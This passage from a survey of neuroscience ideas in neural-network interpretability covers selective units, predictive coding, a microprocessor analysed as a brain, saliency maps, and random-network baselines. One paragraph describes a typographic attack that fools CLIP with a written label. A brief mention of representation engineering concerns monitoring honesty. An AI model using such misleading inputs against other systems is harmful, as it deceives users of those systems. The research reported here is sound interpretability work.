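The team then examined units in two later image classifiers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, that earlier work had labelled bus detectors. That work had scored each unit by how well the part of an image where it was active overlapped with hand-marked outlines of objects. None of the units had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most. The unit with the best overlap score in a GoogLeNet trained on objects had no buses in its top 100, although on average it responded about three times as strongly to buses as to other pictures.

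These results refute the strong reading of "object detector", but the test was stricter than the original one. Zhou's workers could name any theme they saw in the highlighted regions, whereas Gale's team used only the label that came with each photograph. If a unit responds to a bus in the background of a picture labelled as something else, the response counts as an error. So does a response to a wing pattern that monarchs share with other butterflies, and Gale's team suggests that the monarch unit responds to some feature that is merely more common in monarchs.

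Bowers and his colleagues had found perfectly selective units elsewhere, in small recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. The units appeared when the networks had to remember several words at once, but not when they learned words one at a time. Overlapping patterns can be ambiguous when several words are remembered together. If "cat" activates units 1 and 2, "dog" 3 and 4, "pig" 1 and 3, and "hen" 2 and 4, then "cat" with "dog" activates the same four units as "pig" with "hen". Giving each word its own unit avoids the confusion. AlexNet identifies one image at a time, so it doesn't have this problem. But it is also vastly larger than those networks, and Gale and colleagues acknowledge that size could explain the difference instead.

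### Removing selective units

Removing cells, as Lettvin's surgeon did, is the right way to test how much they matter. Morcos and colleagues did this with networks that classified handwritten digits and photographs, silencing one unit at a time and measuring how much performance fell. If the networks relied mainly on selective units, silencing the most selective ones should have reduced performance the most.

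In the digit network, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In networks trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.43, so the more selective units tended to matter less. The team found that networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels depended more on individual units than networks that had learned real patterns. They warned that studying highly selective units might mislead researchers about how a network works.

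Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a single unit can badly damage accuracy on a few classes while barely changing the average. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, they silenced a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Each class counts equally in the average, so those two classes account for about half of the overall drop. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. Removing units with high class selectivity tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class, even though selectivity was a poor guide to overall damage.

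The damage to the worst-affected of 365 classes will always look large, since some class has to come last. The match between the units and the classes harmed by removing them is more convincing, because removing a bed unit would be unlikely to harm youth hostels most by chance. But the network could still recognise many bedrooms without the unit. When the team removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most harmed a given class, the first five lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points on average and the first ten by more than 40. Removing random units had a negligible effect. Several units therefore contribute to each class. Other networks also contain units that hardly matter. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some units that were important for most classes, some for only a few and some for none.

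Ablation disturbs a network that learned to work with the unit in place, so it can't reveal whether the network needed selective units to begin with. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore intervened during training by adding a term to the error measure that rewarded or penalised class selectivity.

Discouraging selectivity did little harm. One network trained on small photographs lost more than half its selectivity with no loss of accuracy, and nearly all of it with a loss of about 2 per cent. In another network, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 per cent. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. In a follow-up study, which Leavitt and Morcos describe in their later essay, less selective networks also performed better on naturally degraded images.

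Image classifiers evidently don't need units devoted to single classes. This doesn't contradict the finding about the bed unit, since a network may rely on a unit that it wouldn't have needed if it had been trained differently. It is also weak evidence about selectivity for simpler features. *Selectivity considered harmful* cites a 2018 study in which silencing units that strongly preferred one angle of line reduced accuracy more than silencing units with weak preferences. Edges help a network recognise nearly everything, unlike a unit that responds only to youth hostels.

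### Photographs, drawings and written names in CLIP

None of these image classifiers had anything like the Halle Berry cell, which responded to her written name as well as her face. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) reported such units in CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images from the internet with their captions. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man, and an image of the word "spider". Others responded to particular celebrities in photographs, drawings and writing. The part of CLIP that processes images receives only pixels, so it had learned to recognize some written words by sight.

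These units resemble the cells of 2005 more closely than anything in AlexNet does, and the training task helps explain why. A photograph of a spider and a picture of the word "spider" are likely to have similar captions, so a network that has to predict which caption belongs to which image benefits from treating them alike.

The team reasoned that if a written word activates the same units as the object it names, a label should be able to make the model misidentify what it is attached to. They stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple. CLIP had identified the apple correctly before, but with the label attached it gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7 per cent. Another unit responded both to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs, and when the team put dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank.

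Few claims about selective units have led to such a clear prediction, and this one came true. The prediction owed more to examining the units than to comparing them with the brain. A patient whose cell responds to Halle Berry's name doesn't mistake the printed name for the actress, so the human recordings gave no reason to expect the network to make that error. Adding labels changed the image rather than the units, so the test couldn't show how much any particular unit contributed to the error.

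CLIP's units also responded to related subjects. One for Barack Obama responded more weakly to Michelle Obama, and one for morning responded to pictures of breakfast. Goh and colleagues thought these associations distinguished the units from grandmother cells as many neuroscientists understand them. Bowers's version would allow for weaker responses to similar things, but many of the units also respond to things with no apparent connection to their main subject, like the InceptionV1 unit that responded to both cats and cars. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by representing them with overlapping directions, so that a single unit helps represent several features.

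## Predictive coding as a network design and a learning rule, 1999 to 2026

Predictive coding is a theory about what one part of the brain sends to another, whereas edge detectors and grandmother cells are ideas about what a single cell responds to. According to the theory, higher areas predict the activity of lower ones, and the lower areas pass up only the prediction errors. Engineers have used a similar method to compress signals since the 1950s, because a receiver that can predict most of a signal needs only the remainder.

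Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard made the theory prominent in 1999 by using it to explain end-stopping in the visual cortex, where some cells that respond to a short line at a particular angle respond much less when the line extends beyond their receptive field. Rao and Ballard proposed that these cells signal errors in a higher area's predictions. Lines in natural scenes usually continue, so the higher area, which covers more of the scene, can predict the middle of a long line from its ends. A short line on its own is harder to predict and leaves a larger error.

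Rao and Ballard built a small simulated network and trained it on patches of five photographs. Its first level developed filters resembling edges and bars, as many other methods do when trained on photographs. Of 32 error units in the middle of that level, 28 were end-stopped, meaning that they responded to long bars at less than half their peak response. After Rao and Ballard cut the feedback from the level above, only five remained end-stopped.

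### How activity settles

The network changes on two timescales. While it processes an image, the activity at each level shifts until the predictions from above and the evidence from below agree as closely as possible. Then the weights change by a small amount.

Take one unit with activity x. It predicts that the activity below it, y, will be w times x, and the level above predicts that x itself will be m. The network minimises an energy made up of the squared errors:

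E = (y − wx)² / 2σ₁² + (x − m)² / 2σ₂²

The variances σ₁² and σ₂² determine how much each error counts, with noisier signals counting for less. If both variances are 1, moving downhill on E gives two rules:

change in x = γ × [w(y − wx) − (x − m)]

change in w = α × (y − wx) × x

Here γ and α are small step sizes. The full model has many units at each level and adds terms that keep activities and weights small. The rule for w uses only the error at one end of the connection and the activity at the other. Neuroscientists call such a rule local and believe connections in the brain change largely this way.

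Suppose the observation y is 3, the weight w is 2, and the level above predicts that x will be 1. If x starts at 1, it predicts an observation of 2, so the error below is 1 and the error above is 0. With γ at 0.1, the first step raises x by 0.1 × (2 × 1 − 0), to 1.2. The next two steps raise it to 1.3 and 1.35, and it eventually settles at 1.4. The prediction is then 2.8, which leaves an error of 0.2 below and 0.4 above. These balance because the update multiplies the lower error by the weight of 2. The energy has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. The weight then rises by α × 0.2 × 1.4, so the same activity will predict a slightly higher observation.

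### PredNet and what happens inside it

Even when engineers build prediction units and error units into a network, researchers can still test whether it works as the theory says. Lotter, Kreiman and Cox designed the best-known modern attempt, PredNet, to predict the next frame of a video (*Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning*, 2016). Each layer predicts its own input and sends the error up to the next layer, while information that helps with the predictions flows down.

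PredNet differs from the 1999 model in several ways. Each upper layer receives the errors of the layer below as input, so it predicts processed errors instead of the lower layer's estimate of the scene. The network makes just one pass down and one pass up per frame, so its activity doesn't settle. It learns its weights through backpropagation, the standard training method, which works backwards from the output error to calculate how much each weight contributed. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review, places PredNet among networks inspired by the theory, apart from purer models that use only local rules.

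The team trained PredNet on about 41,000 frames from a car driving around Germany and tested it on dashboard videos from Los Angeles. Its mean squared error was 0.00313, compared with 0.00795 for repeating the last frame. A similar network that passed activations up instead of errors is a more useful comparison. It scored 0.00367, so passing errors up evidently helped. Doing so from the lowest layer alone brought the score down to 0.00341, about half of the total improvement.

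In other experiments, PredNet's units resembled cells in monkeys. Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2018), in *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties*, described bursts of activity when an object appeared and when it vanished, and weaker responses to long bars than to short ones. Cutting the feedback from the second layer to the first reduced this weakening by a median of 16 per cent in the error units. Silencing a higher visual area by cooling it has a similar effect in monkeys. After training on five pairs of images, PredNet also responded more strongly when the second image was the wrong one. All types of unit did so, including those that make the predictions, so the effect isn't specific to the error units. The team published the work in 2020 as *A neural network trained for prediction mimics diverse features of biological neurons*.

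The controls were most informative for faces. PredNet's error units responded more to caricatures than to average faces, as some monkey cells do. An untrained PredNet showed the same difference, probably because caricatures tend to have sharper edges and higher contrast. Training PredNet on rotating faces increased the difference, but training VGG16, an ordinary image classifier, to tell faces apart also increased it in that network. Predictive coding is therefore one of several ways to produce this resemblance to monkey cells.

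Rane, Szügyi and colleagues (2019), in *PredNet and Predictive Coding*, tested whether the layers cooperate as the theory says, which none of these earlier tests had examined. They used 220,000 short videos of people handling objects. PredNet often just copied the last frame. When a thumb might move up, move down or stay still, it blurred the area. The average error grew from the lower layers to the upper ones. Under the theory, it should shrink, because each level should explain away part of the signal. Models trained to reduce only the lowest layer's error also predicted better than models trained to reduce the errors at every layer, as Lotter's team had already found with its own videos. Rane and colleagues concluded that those models worked as two parts, a lowest layer that generated the next frame and an ordinary deep network above it that supplied context.

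The growing errors are weaker evidence than they seem, because the team had trained eight of its ten models to reduce only the lowest error, and nothing in training pushed the others down. Comparing predicted frames also gives an advantage to a network trained only to predict frames. When Lotter and colleagues tested how well a readout could tell faces apart, the version that reduced every layer's error did better, although it was worse at estimating a car's steering angle. PredNet predicts video well and sends errors upwards, but it doesn't depend on every level reducing its own errors, a central part of the theory.

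### The relation to backpropagation

Backpropagation is hard to reconcile with biology because the correct change to a weight depends on every weight between it and the output. If predictive coding gave the same changes with a local rule, the brain might be able to learn the way artificial networks do. Whittington and Bogacz reported in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* (2017) that predictive coding could come close to producing the same weight changes as backpropagation.

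Their network learns from labelled examples. During training, the input is fixed at one end and the label at the other, and the activity in the layers between them settles. The predictions run from the input towards the label, so no layer predicts the image, unlike in Rao and Ballard's model. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* explains that when there is no label, the errors fall to zero and the remaining units take the same values as those in an ordinary network with the same weights. A researcher who examined such a network only while it was classifying new images would therefore find no activity in its error units.

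Learning also differs in the earlier example, where an input of 1 passes through a weight of 1 to a hidden unit, and then through a weight of 2 to an output whose label is 3. An ordinary network computes 1 at the hidden unit and 2 at the output, an error of 1. Backpropagation changes the second weight in proportion to the error times the hidden activity, which is 1. For the first weight, it multiplies the error by the second weight and the input, which gives 2. In the predictive coding network, the hidden unit first settles at 1.4, and the weight changes then depend on the remaining errors, 0.4 at the hidden unit and 0.2 at the output.

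| Method | Hidden activity | Change to first weight | Change to second weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Predictive coding | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Predictive coding with fixed predictions | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The table shows the weight changes before they are multiplied by the learning rate. Both methods increase both weights, but backpropagation increases the first weight twice as much as the second, while predictive coding increases it only about 1.4 times as much.

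The last row adds the "fixed prediction assumption", as Rosenbaum (2021) calls it in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*. The network calculates all its predictions in a first pass and holds them constant while the activity settles. The output error then stays at 1, and the hidden activity rises to 3, where its own error of 2 balances the effect of the output error. The weight changes now match backpropagation exactly. But a hidden activity of 3 would predict an output of 6, twice the label, so it no longer makes sense as the network's best estimate.

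*Relaxing the Constraints on Predictive Coding Models* (2020) reports that Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley extended the correspondence to arbitrary network layouts that year. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (2022), the settled errors follow the same layer-by-layer formula as backpropagation, provided the network evaluates it at the values from the first pass. Rosenbaum points out that the usual derivation of predictive coding doesn't produce this condition, so researchers have to add it.

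Rosenbaum also proved that with a step size of 1, the modified method finds the exact answer in as many rounds as there are layers. Each layer's error stays at zero until one round sets it to its final value, and it doesn't change after that. Skipping the updates that change nothing gives ordinary backpropagation. Rosenbaum describes the modified method as "backpropagation with extra steps", and argues that any brain circuit able to run it could run backpropagation directly. The equivalence therefore gives predictive coding no clear advantage in biological plausibility.

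Predictive coding still learns without the assumption. In Rosenbaum's test on handwritten digits, a five-layer network reached about the same accuracy with either method, although predictive coding took 31 seconds and backpropagation took 8. Even after more than 100 rounds of settling, predictive coding's weight changes were close to backpropagation's in the last two layers but still quite different in the first two. On a larger network for small colour photographs, the unmodified method failed, and its error grew during training. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* treats the settling of activity before the weights change as a separate learning principle.

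The correspondence also complicates the idea that error units signal surprise. Rosenbaum examined VGG-19, a large image classifier, on a picture it had correctly labelled "triceratops". The prediction errors were largest on the triceratops, the least surprising part of the picture given its label. These errors measure how strongly each part of the network affects the final error, and an expected object can affect it a great deal. When Rosenbaum deliberately gave another picture the wrong label, the errors were much larger overall, so they do partly track surprise. Rosenbaum checked only a few pictures, but the results suggest that a network's response to surprise may not be a prediction error, and that the lack of such a response may not be evidence against predictive coding.

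### Training networks of more than 100 layers

Researchers have struggled to train deep networks with predictive coding. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) identified two causes in *μPC*. First, signals can shrink or grow at every layer. If each layer passed on 90 per cent of the signal, only about a millionth would remain after 128 layers. Second, the energy becomes very steep in some directions and almost flat in others, like a long, narrow valley. Steps small enough not to overshoot the sides make hardly any progress along the floor, so the activity takes a long time to settle.

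μPC deals with the first problem by multiplying each hidden layer's prediction by 1/√(NL), where N is the number of units in a layer and L is the number of layers. The scaling comes from earlier work on backpropagation. With it, the team trained networks of up to 128 layers, which they believed to be the deepest anyone had trained with a local rule. Accuracy reached about 98 per cent on handwritten digits after five passes through the training images, and about 89 per cent on pictures of clothing in fewer than 15. Step sizes chosen for an 8-layer network also worked for one with 128 layers, which avoided a costly search.

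The achievement was making very deep networks trainable, since ordinary networks with two or three layers can do about as well on these tasks. The narrow valley remained and got worse during training. The team used as many settling steps as there were hidden layers, and performance suffered with only one step.

μPC may also owe some of its success to backpropagation. In the worked example, the settled energy was 0.1, a fifth of the ordinary network's squared error of 0.5 (half of 1²). Innocenti and colleagues proved that for simplified linear networks with μPC's scaling, the two quantities become equal as the layers become much wider than the network is deep. Predictive coding then makes the same weight changes as backpropagation. At the start of training, this needed a width of about 32 times the depth, whereas the deepest networks in the main experiments were only four times as wide as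 they were deep. The match also broke down during training in large networks. The 128-layer networks were therefore probably not just doing backpropagation by another route, although there is no full theory of why they trained so well.

*Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a thesis that includes the μPC work, calls it a first step towards more complex architectures. The μPC experiments did not include convolutional networks or transformers, and they did not establish whether the method could use less computation or memory than backpropagation.

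### Networks trained to save energy

A stronger claim is that ordinary training can produce predictive coding without anyone building it in. Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, tested this with a single layer of 784 connected units, one for each pixel in a picture of a handwritten digit. The network saw ten digits in a row, always in counting order, with 0 following 9. At each step a unit received the brightness of its pixel plus signals from the other units:

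total input = pixel + signals from other units

Training reduced the average absolute value of this total, which the team treated as a stand-in for the energy that brains spend on firing and on sending signals between cells. The network could not change the pixels' brightness, so it had to cancel their input with signals from other units. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, the best signal from the other units is −0.8.

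The trained networks learned to cancel the next digit, and their predictions became sharper as the sequence went on. The team then looked for units that specialised in prediction or error. They called a unit a prediction unit if its typical total input differed reliably from zero near the end of a sequence, and an error unit if its response changed when a digit appeared out of order. On average they found about 17 prediction units and 552 error units, with some units counting as both. The definition of an error unit was evidently broad, since it covered about 70 per cent of the network.

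The ablation was more convincing because it caused the kind of specific damage the theory predicts. With the prediction units silenced, the network still made a rough prediction at the second step, but its predictions no longer improved as it saw more digits. Silencing the same number of other units had little effect. The team repeated the result with colour photographs, where networks of 3,072 units had on average fewer than two prediction units.

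The title's claim about energy is harder to defend. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the total input is almost the same as training the network to predict its input with the sign reversed. They argue that predicting the input does not by itself amount to predictive coding, so the separate groups of units still count as a finding. But they also trained networks to keep their outputs and weights small. Some of these networks used about as little energy by the team's own measure, through broad inhibition that was not aimed at the next digit. Saving energy therefore did not require predictive coding, and the result depended largely on choosing total input as the quantity to minimise.

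The design had only one layer, so it also lacked the hierarchy that Rao and Ballard described. The team did see a rudimentary hierarchy in the way a few slow prediction units acted on many faster error units. The digits came in a fixed order, which made prediction easier than it would be in most videos.

Two later studies extended the idea. *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model* (Zhang, Chitic and Bohté, 2025) applied it to units that send brief pulses, as brain cells do. *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency* (Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann, 2025) trained a network on a series of small patches from a scene, along with signals about each eye movement. The network learned to cancel what the eye would see after moving. This is harder than predicting the next digit, but the training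 again minimised total input, so the same objection applies.

Efficient coding alone also predicts much of this. The review *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* argues that prediction follows from efficiently coding any sequence whose successive parts are related, so prediction needs no separate theory.

### Why predicting the next token is different

Learning to predict the next token does not by itself make a language model a predictive coder, because a network can be good at prediction without having units that carry prediction errors. Prediction and predictive coding are most easily confused in studies that match language models to brain recordings. The same review notes that the phrase "predictive coding" is ambiguous.

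Suppose a model gives "horizontal" a probability of 0.9 as the next word after "The opposite of vertical is". If "horizontal" is correct, the error used in training is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. When someone uses the finished model, nothing calculates this error.

If "horizontal" comes next, it enters the residual stream as the same vector whether the model had given it a probability of 0.9 or 0.001. A predictive coding network would pass upward only the part it had failed to predict. Nothing in the transformer's design or training objective requires a layer to predict the one below it, or to remove what it predicted correctly.

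Models of vision differ in how they use prediction errors. In *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway*, units represent features that help predict what comes next, and the errors train the network. In *Predictive coding networks for temporal prediction*, separate units carry the errors while the network is running. Like the first model, an ordinary language model learns from its prediction errors and has no separate units built to carry them.

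A transformer might still learn to cancel expected input, since nothing prevents it. To show this, researchers would have to find components that remove the predictable part of a signal, confirm that an untrained network lacks them, and show that expected input passes through at full strength when they are silenced. Low next-token error can't replace these tests, because any model that learned its task well would have it.

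## Neuroscience methods tried on systems that are fully known, 2017 to 2026

Interpretability researchers borrowed methods as well as concepts from neuroscience. Neuroscientists had long used tuning curves, lesions and decoding to study brains, but they can rarely check the results, because nobody has a correct account of a brain to compare them with. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore analysed a computer chip, whose workings are fully known, as if it were a brain.

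### A chip treated as a brain

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502 chip, which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, connect. A simulation based on this wiring was accurate enough to run real games. They ran ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour.

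Students of electrical engineering learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves numbers between small stores called registers or sends them to a unit that does arithmetic. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to a similar description.

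For the lesions, they held one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. This had no effect for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 186 transistors stopped only one game. These carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude from this result that some of them are specific to *Donkey Kong*. Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) describes a similar imaginary study, in which a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She learns that a computer needs its video card to display video, but not how a computer works.

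To draw tuning curves, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they showed was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because the chip did different things at different stages of the game, and those stages also differed in brightness.

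The methods for studying connections did a little better. One algorithm sorted the transistors around three registers into types by their wiring. Some of the types matched real functions, such as holding data in time with the chip's clock, although physically the chip has only one type of transistor. Another method, Granger causality, tests whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps its results. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in *Donkey Kong* it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

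Finally, they used dimension reduction, which approximates each part's activity as a weighted sum of a few shared patterns. They reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, choosing that number by hand because it gave the most interpretable result. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip does use both signals, but finding them doesn't explain how it adds two numbers.

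Jonas and Kording suggested several reasons for these failures. Each game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so a lesion can't isolate one. Their dimension reduction method treated the chip's activity as a sum of patterns, but transistors often don't combine that way. It also didn't account for the chip's hierarchy of transistors, gates and adders. They thought they would have done better if they had known to look for an adder.

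A common objection is that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning specialist quoted by a Slashdot reader, called the 6502 "about as different from a brain as it could be". Jonas and Kording accepted many of the differences, including that neurons are noisy and slow, have far more inputs than transistors, and work in parallel on a huge scale. But they argued that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, and that a method that fails on a simple processor is unlikely to succeed on a brain.

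That answer is only partly convincing. Lesions might be more informative in brains, because brains usually tolerate the loss of a single cell, while jamming one transistor can stop a chip completely. The answer is weaker against the tuning result, because a transistor can be tuned to brightness without helping to produce it. A neuroscientist therefore needs more than a tuning curve to establish what a cell does.

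### Artificial networks as a testing ground

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposed testing neuroscience methods on trained artificial networks, because they are closer to brains than a chip is but just as open to experiment. Lindsay also saw an advantage in not knowing how a trained network works, because researchers who know the answer may steer their analysis towards it. A method would pass the test if it led to a prediction that a further experiment confirmed.

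Lindsay illustrated this with a network that classifies handwritten digits obscured by different kinds of visual noise. Demixed principal component analysis, a form of dimension reduction, is meant to separate activity that varies with the digit from activity that varies with the noise. If it succeeds, a researcher can delete the noise components and check whether the network becomes more accurate, as the analysis implies it should. She ranked the possible outcomes in four grades: no usable result, a vague intuition, an idea specific enough to test, and a confirmed prediction. She also wanted researchers to choose their tests in advance and publish the failures. Some methods are hard to test this way. Methods for analysing brain rhythms are one example, because most artificial networks have no similar rhythms.

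Researchers had already tested some methods in this way. When they silenced selective units in image classifiers, for instance, they found that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's overall importance. Lindsay also cited a 2019 study that cast doubt on representational similarity analysis, a popular way to compare networks with brains. In this method, a researcher measures how differently a system responds to each pair of inputs, such as a cat and a dog, and does the same for a second system. The researcher then correlates the two sets of differences to get a similarity score, without having to match units to cells. The 2019 study found that the scores depended partly on properties of the networks unrelated to their function.

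For example, suppose a layer has two units, and three pictures produce the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second and third pictures are equally far from the first. Now multiply every weight into the first unit by 10 and divide every weight out of it by 10. The network's output stays the same for every picture, but the second picture is now ten times as far from the first as the third is.

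*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analysed the problem mathematically in deep linear networks, whose units output a weighted sum of their inputs. Where the task left the activations free to vary, the similarity scores fluctuated unpredictably as the weights moved between solutions. The scores were stable only under constraints that forced a unique pattern of similarities. Even then, two networks that computed the same function under different constraints did not match perfectly.

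*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reported a related problem in networks that had learned known tasks. Each network had to output two features of its input. Networks trained on the same two features should have the highest similarity scores, followed by networks that shared one feature. The actual scores differed substantially from this pattern, because networks represent some features more strongly than others even when they compute both. Similarity scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a network and a brain compute the same thing.

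### The case against saliency maps

Leavitt and Morcos argued in 2020 that relying on intuition had produced illusory progress in interpretability. One of their two main examples was the saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer, such as the ears in a photograph of a cat. Most saliency methods calculate how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In the nine-pixel network, the upright-line unit's map for an upright line would be shaped like a plus sign, because the corner pixels have weights of zero.

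The maps looked sensible, and researchers used them widely, including on medical scans. Two networks that give the same output for every input should have the same map, but later tests found that with many methods they did not. Some maps also changed when researchers altered the input in ways that did not affect the network's predictions.

The most damaging test came in 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the networks' learned weights with random ones. Many saliency methods produced almost the same maps as before, and the same happened with networks trained on shuffled labels. Even an edge detector, which uses no information about the network, often produced a very similar picture. Leavitt and Morcos attributed this to the methods' tendency to emphasise edges, which people also find important, so a map can look right whatever the network is doing.

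The maps also did little to help people understand networks. In a 2017 experiment, they did not improve people's predictions of how a network would answer questions about images. A 2020 study found only a weak improvement. Researchers have since developed more reliable methods, although some methods designed to fix earlier faults had serious faults of their own.

Leavitt and Morcos also showed how to make a vague hypothesis testable. No experiment could disprove "Selective units are the foundation of the network", while "The network contains selective units" could be disproved, but confirming it would reveal little about how the network works. Their strongest version compared two accounts. If the network relies on single units, silencing those selective for curves should impair its recognition of round objects, and silencing the most selective should impair it most. If it relies on directions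 spread across many units, silencing a curve direction should do more damage than silencing single units.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that methods based on intervention come closer to this standard but still fall short. A testable claim needs a stable part to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for failure.

### Circuits of cells and states of a population

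Neuroscientists also disagree about whether to explain thinking through single cells or whole populations of cells. Supporters of the Sherringtonian view expect to explain it by tracing connections from one nerve cell to the next, as Charles Sherrington did for reflexes. The Hopfieldian view is named after John Hopfield, who showed how a network could compute through activity spread across many units. On this view, a population's activity is a point in a space with one dimension for each cell, and thinking is movement through that space or from one such space to another.

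Both sides accept that groups of cells can carry information together, but they disagree about whether the main explanation lies in the connections between particular cells or in the space that the population forms. In a circuit account of how a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, for example, some cells detect motion and others add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold. Hopfieldians count it in their favour that many cells in the second group don't add up evidence individually, although their combined activity does.

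They also point to cells that respond to combinations of conditions. Suppose two cells send signals a and b, each 0 or 1, and a later cell must respond only when exactly one signal is 1. No weighted sum of a and b can separate those cases with a single threshold. If a third cell is active only when both signals are 1, the later cell can use the sum a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when exactly one signal is 1 and 0 otherwise. In one memory experiment, the activity of cells in monkeys' prefrontal cortex varied in fewer independent ways when the monkeys made mistakes. This difference disappeared when researchers left out the cells' responses to combinations.

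The account of curve detectors in InceptionV1 is Sherringtonian, since it depends on the weights between particular units. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) took the population approach. Drawing on cognitive neuroscience, they analysed AI systems mainly through representations rather than neurons or circuits, and tried to monitor and change high-level properties such as honesty and power-seeking. In a simple version, a researcher records a language model's residual stream on honest and dishonest statements, finds a direction that separates the two, and adds that direction to the stream to see whether the model's answers change.

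*Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (2024) also adopted the name. For each layer it examined, it took the direction in which the selected activations varied most, treated it as a single concept, and used it to locate errors in a model's step-by-step reasoning. But the direction of largest variation may not correspond to the concept a researcher has in mind. In the 6502, for example, dimension reduction mostly found timing and control signals. A stronger test is to push activations along a direction and check whether the behaviour changes, which Jonas and Kording did not try with their six patterns. Even if the behaviour does change, the test doesn't show how the model computes the direction.

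In neuroscience, neither starting from components nor starting from behaviour has a clear record of success. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) argues that researchers who start from either one have overstated what they can deliver.

### Explanations of random networks

Other methods have also failed the test that undermined saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several that have given plausible explanations of random networks, including probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction. The last two involve interventions, which are supposed to provide stronger evidence. Circuit discovery searches for a small set of components that reproduces a behaviour. Causal abstraction matches a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm, often by swapping states between inputs.

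The remedy the paper proposes is to repeat the whole analysis on random versions of the network and count how many do at least as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (number of random networks + 1)

If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches.

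The paper applied this test to BERT, again using probes that classified film reviews. The probes did far better than chance at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed the test. The other layers also contained information about parts of speech, but much of it was already present in the token vectors before the first layer, and random layers preserved it.

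Another experiment tried to recover the latitude and longitude of places from their names using Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the random versions kept the trained token vectors, so the comparison measured what the later layers added. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, and random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was statistically clear. The later layers had therefore learned something about geography, but comparing the model with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

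Some researchers expect better methods to solve these problems one at a time. The paper responds that many improvements so far, such as limiting a probe's complexity, are statistical remedies that researchers could apply more consistently.

Beating random networks is still a weak test, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. The paper gives an example with two units that each copy the same on-off input, and an output that is on if either unit is on. Ablating either unit alone doesn't change the output, which suggests that neither matters. An explanation that includes only the first unit reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one that includes only the second.

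Switching on either unit while the input is off turns the output on, which only the explanation with both units predicts. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations, so the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of choosing one.

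## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate, 2018 to 2026

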